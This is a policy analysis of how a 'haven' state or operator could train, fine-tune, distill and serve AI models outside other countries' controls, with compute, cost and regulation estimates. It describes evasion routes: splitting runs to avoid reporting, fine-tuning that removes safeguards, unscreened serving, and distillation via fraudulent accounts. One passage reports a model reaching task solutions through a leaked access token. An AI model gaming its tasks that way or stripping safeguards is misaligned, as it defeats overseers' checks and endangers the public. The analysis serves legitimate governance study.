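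The disadvantage of spreading training over many sites is the extra hardware it requires. If Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight sites is right, a haven would need about 49,000 H100s instead of 32,500 to train an equally good model in 90 days, and 50% more electricity. The factor might be close to one for a large model, as Google's results suggest, but it can't fall significantly below one. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain relevant because low-communication training changes how developers can use their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need.

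These methods might make chips easier to get by letting a haven combine small lots of different chips, whereas an ordinary run would need tens of thousands of compatible ones in one place. Google used such a method to train a model on two generations of its TPUs that ran at different speeds, and the model did about as well as with full synchronisation. A haven would still have to obtain enough chips in total. Its research programme would gain less from the new methods, because a laboratory can already run unrelated experiments in different places.

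A training run spread over several countries would be harder for any one government to stop. INTELLECT-1 was trained on chips on different continents, so borders are not a technical obstacle. But each additional country has a government that could close a site or demand information. The United States would also keep its power over the chips wherever they were, and its November 2026 rule already adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

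A haven might host only the organisers of a pooled run. They could ignore orders from abroad, but contributors in other countries would still have to obey their own laws. A government could prosecute a company that lent a thousand chips much more easily than it could find hundreds of people with one or two each. It would have little reason to pursue contributors to a run as small as Pluralis-8B.

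### Which rules would still work?

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned that governments would lose points where they can exercise control. A developer might divide a run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees a workload large enough to report, which the researchers call compute structuring. If a network had no central operator, officials would also have nobody they could order to switch off a dangerous model. No training network was that decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

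The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were less worried that year. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres for a frontier training run, even one spread across many locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about large customers. Transformer added that reinforcement learning might weaken this argument, because it doesn't need very large sites or new fibre.

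Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed several legal compute thresholds using only sites too small to fall under existing or proposed registration rules. The simulations extrapolate far beyond real training runs, and Rahman acknowledges that the results become much less certain at the largest scales.

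Rahman's main recommendation is a register of AI chip owners, with mandatory reporting of every sale and transfer. This should work particularly well against spread-out training, which requires more chips than training at a single site. Location checks built into the chips would show where they had gone, and it would be a warning if a large number stopped responding. Rahman would also require owners to register any cluster that exceeded a limit on either speed or memory, because memory determines how large a model a site can train. The other recommended measures are rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary financial investigations. Rahman doubts that limiting internet speed or monitoring traffic would help much.

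Several of these measures need the host government's help, which a haven would refuse. Other countries would then have to rely on chipmakers' sales records, location checks and people who leave and are willing to talk. Chips sold before the register or the location checks existed would be the hardest to trace, so a haven that expected such rules would have good reason to buy early.

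## How fast is the cost of a given capability falling?

The computing needed to match an existing model probably falls by a factor of three to twenty each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a small state that couldn't train a frontier-sized model in 2026 could train an equally capable one by about 2030. The leaders would have better models by then, and their lead would matter a great deal for some rules but very little for others.

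Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI finds that computing speed per dollar grows by about 37% a year, so hardware that costs $1 billion today would cost about $390 million in three years. A haven benefits from this only if someone sells it new chips. The rest of the fall comes from better training methods and data, and from what followers learn from the leaders' models. These gains mostly cross borders as files and published papers, so a haven under a chip embargo could still get many of them.

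### Why the estimates differ

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. The older standard figure, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study in which Epoch AI researchers measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it covers only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

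capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer content with last year's capability could therefore reduce ln(training FLOP) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about six times less compute.

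The result is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold falls, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50. They excluded models known to be distilled from stronger ones.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for something a model can already do. The paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks, from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across the score levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is almost 60-fold. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

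Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. If a developer makes up for poor methods with a huge amount of compute, the next model at the same level looks like a great advance. Recalculating without those two models lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16, and Shah accepted that this part of his objection was wrong.

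Shah still thought the estimate was too high. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or have seen the questions in training, and many use more computing for each answer, which training figures don't include. But Shah also thought threefold was too low. For one score, Shah predicted about a 13-fold fall by September 2026, compared with MIRI's 20-fold.

Experiments with small models give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 1.9-fold a year.

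Steven Byrnes gets a similar figure from a different case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, while the program nanochat can now train a model that matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes roughly sixfold of this to cheaper hardware, roughly eightfold to better data, and the rest to better algorithms and more efficient use of the chips. Excluding the hardware savings, the cost again fell about 1.9-fold a year.

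These low rates may not apply to large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, splitting a model into specialised parts saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 75% at 10^25. The small experiments also leave out post-training, the source of many recent gains. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb more poor text without harm.

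Comparing Microsoft's Phi-4 with GPT-4 gives a rate in the middle. Phi-4 was released 21 months after GPT-4 and scored somewhat higher on Epoch AI's capability index. It has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 1/24 of the estimate for GPT-4, so the compute needed fell about sixfold a year. However, Microsoft used larger models, including GPT-4, to write much of the training text, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train those models.

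Catch-up progress is the right measure for a haven as long as it can use other developers' models, because it doesn't have to pay to develop those models itself. If the leading companies prevented distillation completely and nobody released strong open-weight models, a haven's costs would probably fall more slowly, at closer to the lower rates.

### A frontier model three years later

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The table shows what reaching it would take in three years, with a 90-day run on H100s at 40% of their peak speed. It assumes that hardware doesn't improve and that renting an H100 still costs $2 per hour.

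| Yearly fall | Compute after three years | H100s | IT power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 47 MW | $140 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | $5.2 million |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 | 220 kW | $650,000 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 | 12 kW | $34,000 |

If the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, the project would still need a data centre, with cooling equipment no larger than a hospital's. Any of the countries in this comparison could power it, including Albania and Bhutan. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the training run would take slightly less compute than volunteers and small companies pooled to train Covenant-72B in early 2026. At 16-fold, a single server would be enough, so governments would have to worry about individuals as well as havens.

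The highest rate in the table gives a cost about five times lower than the lowest rate does after one year, and 150 times lower after three. A government planning controls for 2029 therefore can't tell from this evidence whether it should be looking for a data centre or for hardware small enough to fit in a cupboard.

The 16-fold row is the least believable. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, far too little to train a model with a trillion parameters in the usual way. A much smaller model would therefore have to match today's best. MIRI's data also cover little more than two years. Byrnes argues that some kinds of saving are limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit.

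Even at the slower rates, the table's estimates cover only one successful training run. They exclude the failed experiments before it and the chips a haven would need to run the finished model. A newcomer without experienced staff might need several attempts, but at the threefold rate even ten would cost only about $52 million.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, and because they can spend the most, they tend to reach new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

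The formula used by Ho and colleagues shows why the lead can last. If a haven and a leading company use the same algorithms and data, b is the same for both, and the difference between their models depends only on compute:

capability gap = k × ln(leader's compute ÷ haven's compute).

With k at 0.168, a leader with ten times the haven's training compute is ahead by 0.39 points. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the haven is about eight months behind. Better algorithms raise both scores equally, so they don't change the gap.

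Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress adds about 0.3 points a year when compute stays fixed, a little over half the frontier's pace. A haven that could no longer buy chips would therefore fall another five or six months behind each year, even if it learned every new method immediately.

In practice, a haven wouldn't learn the leading companies' methods at once, because the companies keep many of them secret. That secrecy may now matter more than the size of their training runs. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a run, a haven with 32,500 H100s could match the compute of the leaders' final training runs. It would still lack their secret methods and the much larger stock of chips they use to find new methods.

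### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer a rough test because they show when a capability has become available to everyone. The lags below come from Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025.

| OpenAI model | Released | First open-weight model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 4 months |
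| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by December 2025 | At least 8 months |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, and Alibaba's best model was only 1.5 points below o3, so some of these lags could easily be off by months. Still, the lag didn't shrink after 2024, even though the compute needed for a given score fell a lot. This pattern is to be expected if Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument is right. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier.

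A haven that trained its own model from scratch would usually end up with a weaker one than these models. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies with large engineering teams and tens of thousands of chips.

A constant lag in months can also mean a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. An eight-month lag in 2025 was therefore a capability gap nearly twice as large as the same lag in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

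### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining

Pretraining seems to have sped up too. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before any post-training, measured by log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the score for that word. Log-perplexity is the average score over many words, and lower is better.

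OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity on this code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability a typical new model gave to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

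gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. The data fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, almost three years older. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

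If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed catch-up and may not last. Either way, OpenAI has the better models now, while a haven has to wait until the methods leak or someone else rediscovers them. A burst of secret progress therefore widens the gap first and lowers the cost for everyone later. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's terms, the performance effect can arrive well before the access effect.

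### When the gap stops protecting anyone

The leaders' advantage matters most where they can use it for defence. If a haven's model can find serious flaws in common software, a better model elsewhere may already have found them, and companies may have installed the fixes. But if a haven's model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, its absolute capability would matter more than how far it trails the frontier. Better models might help design a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to receive it.

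Under an agreement to slow frontier development, the gap matters more at first. A haven eight months behind puts little pressure on companies that keep advancing. But if the leaders stop at an agreed limit, the performance effect stops for them while the access effect continues for the haven. A haven with a tenth of their training compute would reach the limit in about 25 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold and 10 months at 16-fold. A three-year pause would therefore need some way of dealing with such a haven.

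Those times depend on algorithms continuing to improve while the leaders pause, which is uncertain because the leaders make many of the improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in well-known open models, and estimates the compute behind each from the original research paper. About half would have been possible with eight or fewer H100s.

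A haven could therefore continue some of the research itself. But Barnett counted only published experiments, not failures, and among innovations that needed significant compute, the total compute required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. A haven with a few hundred chips would increasingly depend on discoveries made elsewhere.

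### What happens to compute thresholds?

A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models every year. In 10 to 25 months, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25. If California and New York lowered their thresholds from 10^26 FLOP to the 10^25 that Anthropic wants, they would therefore delay this loss of coverage by one or two years.

A government could keep lowering its compute threshold, but the threshold would soon cover developers the government didn't want to regulate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that tracks what 10^26 FLOP can achieve today would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2029. The Swiss universities that trained Apertus in 2025 used more than ten times that much.

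Limits on the number of chips also weaken as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Without an American licence, a data centre may use about 760 H100s for Chinese customers, which is far too few for a frontier training run now. But if the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same number of chips could match a current frontier release in about three and a half years, or in just over two if it falls sixfold a year.

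Barnett also considered limiting compute to slow algorithmic progress, so that thresholds would last longer. Even a limit as low as the compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Tighter supervision of chips in other countries might delay a haven's research, but it couldn't stop the haven from reading research published elsewhere.

Thresholds remain useful for finding the biggest developers, who are likely to discover new dangers first. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend that these developers test their models for emerging risks and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare before the capability spreads. A rule meant to keep a particular capability from everyone would have to rely on tests for that capability, and a haven could refuse to hand over its models for testing.

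## What could a haven host short of frontier pretraining?

Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier for anyone to download, and a haven could run one and sell access to it with a few dozen chips. A few hundred chips would let it train the model further. It would need far more to run thousands of AI agents or to match the leading companies' reinforcement learning.

### Running the strongest open-weight model

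The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Willison thinks no open-weight model had come this close to the leading models before. Open-weight models usually trail by some months, and the leading companies have released newer models since. Anyone can now download Kimi's weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

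The model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, the July release it builds on, so reports about running K3 should apply to both. K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The chips must hold all the weights in memory, although the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (specialised parts) for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the memory such a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the amount of calculation depends only on the active ones. One copy therefore needs several chips to start, but can then answer many requests with little calculation for each.

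vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with free software, gives a minimum of eight GB300 chips, which draw about 16 kilowatts. Older chips work too. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes a copy running on two servers. The cloud company Hyperstack ran one on 32 H100s, which are not on the official hardware list, for $64 an hour. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. A haven under a chip embargo could thus still use its ageing H100s to run new models. A busy commercial service needs more hardware, and according to Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

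### From one server to a frontier run

Three projects show roughly how much computing time further training takes. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 H200-hours for fine-tuning a model for Indian languages. *Thomson* (2026) reports 87,842 B200-hours for additional pretraining, training on people's or models' preferences, and two stages of reinforcement learning. The UAE's MBZUAI fine-tuned the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, on 330 billion tokens. That should take about 33,000 H200-hours at 40% of peak speed.

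The table assumes $2 per hour for an H100 or H200 and $5 for a B200. These projects don't report how many people they needed, so the staff column is a guess. The ranges for agents and for large-scale reinforcement learning are rough calculations, explained below.

| Activity | Chips | IT power | Computing cost | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a few users (Kimi K3 at Hyperstack) | 32 H100s | 46 kW | $46,000 a month | 1–3 | Ready within a day |
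| Fine-tuning (Indic-first model) | 24 H200s | 35 kW | $34,000 | 5–10 | 30 days |
| Distillation (with as many tokens as K2-Horizon's fine-tuning) | 160 H200s | 230 kW | $66,000, plus up to $6.6 million for the answers | 10–30 | 9 days |
| Further training with reinforcement learning (Thomson) | 120 B200s | 250 kW | $440,000 | 10–30 | 30 days |
| Running 1,000 AI agents | 900–11,000 H100s | 1.3–16 MW | $1.3–16 million a month | 20–50 | Continuous |
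| Reinforcement learning at the leaders' scale | 9,100–36,000 H100s | 13–53 MW | $39–157 million | 50–150 | 90 days |
| Complete frontier training run (10^26 FLOP) | 32,500 H100s | 47 MW | $140 million | 120–250 | 90 days |

The fine-tuning figures are on the low side because the Indic-first project did not count tests, retries and discarded runs, and because a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more memory. Standard methods take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for this model, which would fill at least 160 GB300s. A developer can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on.

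The order matters because governments' strongest controls apply to large numbers of chips, and the first four activities need few. Each would use about a quarter of a megawatt or less, which an ordinary data centre can supply and satellite images would hardly reveal. Each would also fit under the American limit of about 760 H100s for serving Chinese customers without a licence. Besides chips, these activities mainly need a file that nobody can recall once thousands of people have copied it.

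Moonshot or Beijing could still decide not to publish the next model. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026, it withheld the weights and said it would release them after more safety work, according to *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026). If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, a haven could keep using the old models or train a weaker one itself. K2-Horizon's largest model took roughly 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, which 780 H200s could do in 90 days for about $3.4 million. MBZUAI reports that the model ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other recent open-weight models, but does less well on expert-level science.

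A new team could learn a lot from that release. It includes the training data, logs from 58 training runs, the code for every stage and an account of MBZUAI's mistakes. For example, MBZUAI gave its practice environments an access token that accidentally opened the university's private repositories, where the model could find solutions to its tasks.

### Is reinforcement learning becoming expensive?

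Reinforcement learning took a small share of the computing in most models whose developers have published the figures. In the Indic-first project, the final run took 763 of about 53,000 recorded chip-hours, or 1.4%. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a small model built from scratch for about €500,000, reports 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours for all post-training. DeepSeek said that training R1, its January 2025 model, from the V3 base model took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 itself had taken.

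The leading companies probably spend a much larger share. xAI indicated in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as its pretraining. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 "substantially larger post-training compute", according to its Kimi blog, and training it on hundreds of types of task together. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. Moonshot doesn't say how much compute this took.

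*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a fixed amount of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the trend may not hold for them. If the share stayed at 28%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would include 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would occupy 9,100 H100s for 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

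The real number of chips could be several times higher, because reinforcement learning uses them inefficiently. Some answers take much longer than others, and other models often have to score the answers. *Thomson* set aside 32 B200s for scoring throughout each stage. During EngGPT2's post-training, the chips ran at less than 10% of their peak speed. At 10%, the same 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 36,000 H100s. A rule that counts FLOP can therefore miss much of this activity. EngGPT2's post-training, for example, took 1.6% of the chip-hours but only 0.6% of the operations.

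A host also needs many ordinary processors to run the simulated tasks. The first version of MBZUAI's system could handle only about 1,024 attempts at once because the ordinary processors couldn't keep up with the AI chips. The university ran the simulated tasks on Amazon's cloud, which a haven might not be allowed to use, but ordinary processors are much easier to buy than AI chips.

Reinforcement learning is thus becoming expensive for a developer that wants to match the leaders across many fields, but teaching an existing model one narrow skill is still cheap. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning for models with 14 and 30 billion parameters on a single server with eight H100s. Larger projects can use several sites to generate the answers that the model learns from. A haven can download K3.1 Pro, whose broad training Moonshot has already paid for, and add only the skill it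 wants, which could be one that a rule elsewhere was meant to keep out of models.

### How many agents could it run?

The cost of running many agents is uncertain. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents cost $22.50 per agent-hour, as much as renting about eleven H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be far cheaper. Willison gives its price as $10 per million output tokens, so an agent that wrote 50 tokens a second would cost $1.80 an hour, plus a charge for the text it read. Based on these costs, a thousand agents would need between 900 and 11,000 H100s. Both estimates are uncertain because the prices include the sellers' profit and the agents did different work.

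Inference may be taking a growing share of AI computing. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference" and a McKinsey forecast that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. But it also cites an August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which found the trend unclear.

A haven needs only enough capacity for the activity that other countries forbid, so these totals are a poor guide to its needs. A small criminal group might need only a single copy of a model. A state that wanted AI agents to do its AI research, or a company with millions of customers, would need thousands of chips, so for them inference is one of the expensive activities.

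Inference is much easier to spread across sites than pretraining. CoreWeave can fit up to nine copies of Kimi K3 in one cabinet of 72 GB300s, and each copy can work independently. An operator could put such cabinets in dozens of existing data centres without fast links between them. Governments would then have to find the customers or the chip purchases, because there would be no single large building to look for.

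### Can the United States stop distillation?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can take very little computing power. In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model by training it on 1,000 examples with answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs.

Buying answers on a large scale costs more. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so 330 billion tokens would cost about $6.6 million. The seller would probably notice too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other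 documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers.

So far, American companies have done more than the government to stop distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had neither put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. It describes a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models. As one technical defence, Anthropic now prevents customers from editing a conversation's history, which had helped some of them extract Claude's reasoning. According to the Business Times, both the companies' defences and the November chip rule threaten the low development costs that have helped Chinese companies compete.

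American companies could refuse customers in a haven too, and look for intermediaries buying on their behalf. But they couldn't stop the haven from running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips and training another model on Kimi's answers. Many such answers are already public. MBZUAI processed 30 public datasets with 16.6 million usable examples, and the titles of some datasets indicate that they came from DeepSeek and Moonshot models. A haven would miss the newest abilities of closed models. It would also suffer if the American measures slowed the Chinese companies whose weights it downloads.

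### Which rules could a haven undercut?

A haven could undercut other countries' bans on certain uses of AI and their safeguard requirements with a single server. If another country required AI services to screen requests for dangerous help, an operator in the haven could offer an open-weight model without screening. The operator could also use fine-tuning, which can remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The other country could punish users on its own territory and order internet providers to block the service, but some users would get around the block.

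How well liability rules work depends on whether a court can seize the operator's assets. Someone harmed by a model could sue in their own country, but might collect nothing if the operator had no assets there and the haven's courts refused to enforce the judgment.

Copyright becomes an issue once a company trains a model in the haven. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. The EU's AI Act is meant to stop companies from avoiding EU copyright law by training elsewhere. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with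 that law, wherever they trained the models.

A haven would need tens of thousands of chips to break a limit on frontier training runs, but only a few hundred to break a ban on further training of strong existing models. Many laws hardly address further training on such a small scale. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. K2-Horizon's fine-tuning used about 2% of the original compute.

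### What other states still control

Countries without leading AI companies or many chips can still regulate foreign developers that want to sell to their people. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give the EU as the main example. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company in a haven would have to follow such rules to sell openly in Europe, even if it broke no law where it was based.

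A government can also close its market to a particular service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order did not stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek's model weights.

Control over market access gives a government much less power over an operator that doesn't want to do business in that market. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and was not subject to EU data protection law. An operator in a haven could make the same argument if it also had no customers or offices in the EU.

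This limit therefore matters most for the expensive activities. Someone who spends $34,000 on fine-tuning may not need any customers, but an operator with 11,000 H100s needs about $16 million a month, and most potential customers live in countries that could block the service or its payments. A rich host government could cover that cost, but it couldn't make a European bank or hospital use a model that was illegal there.
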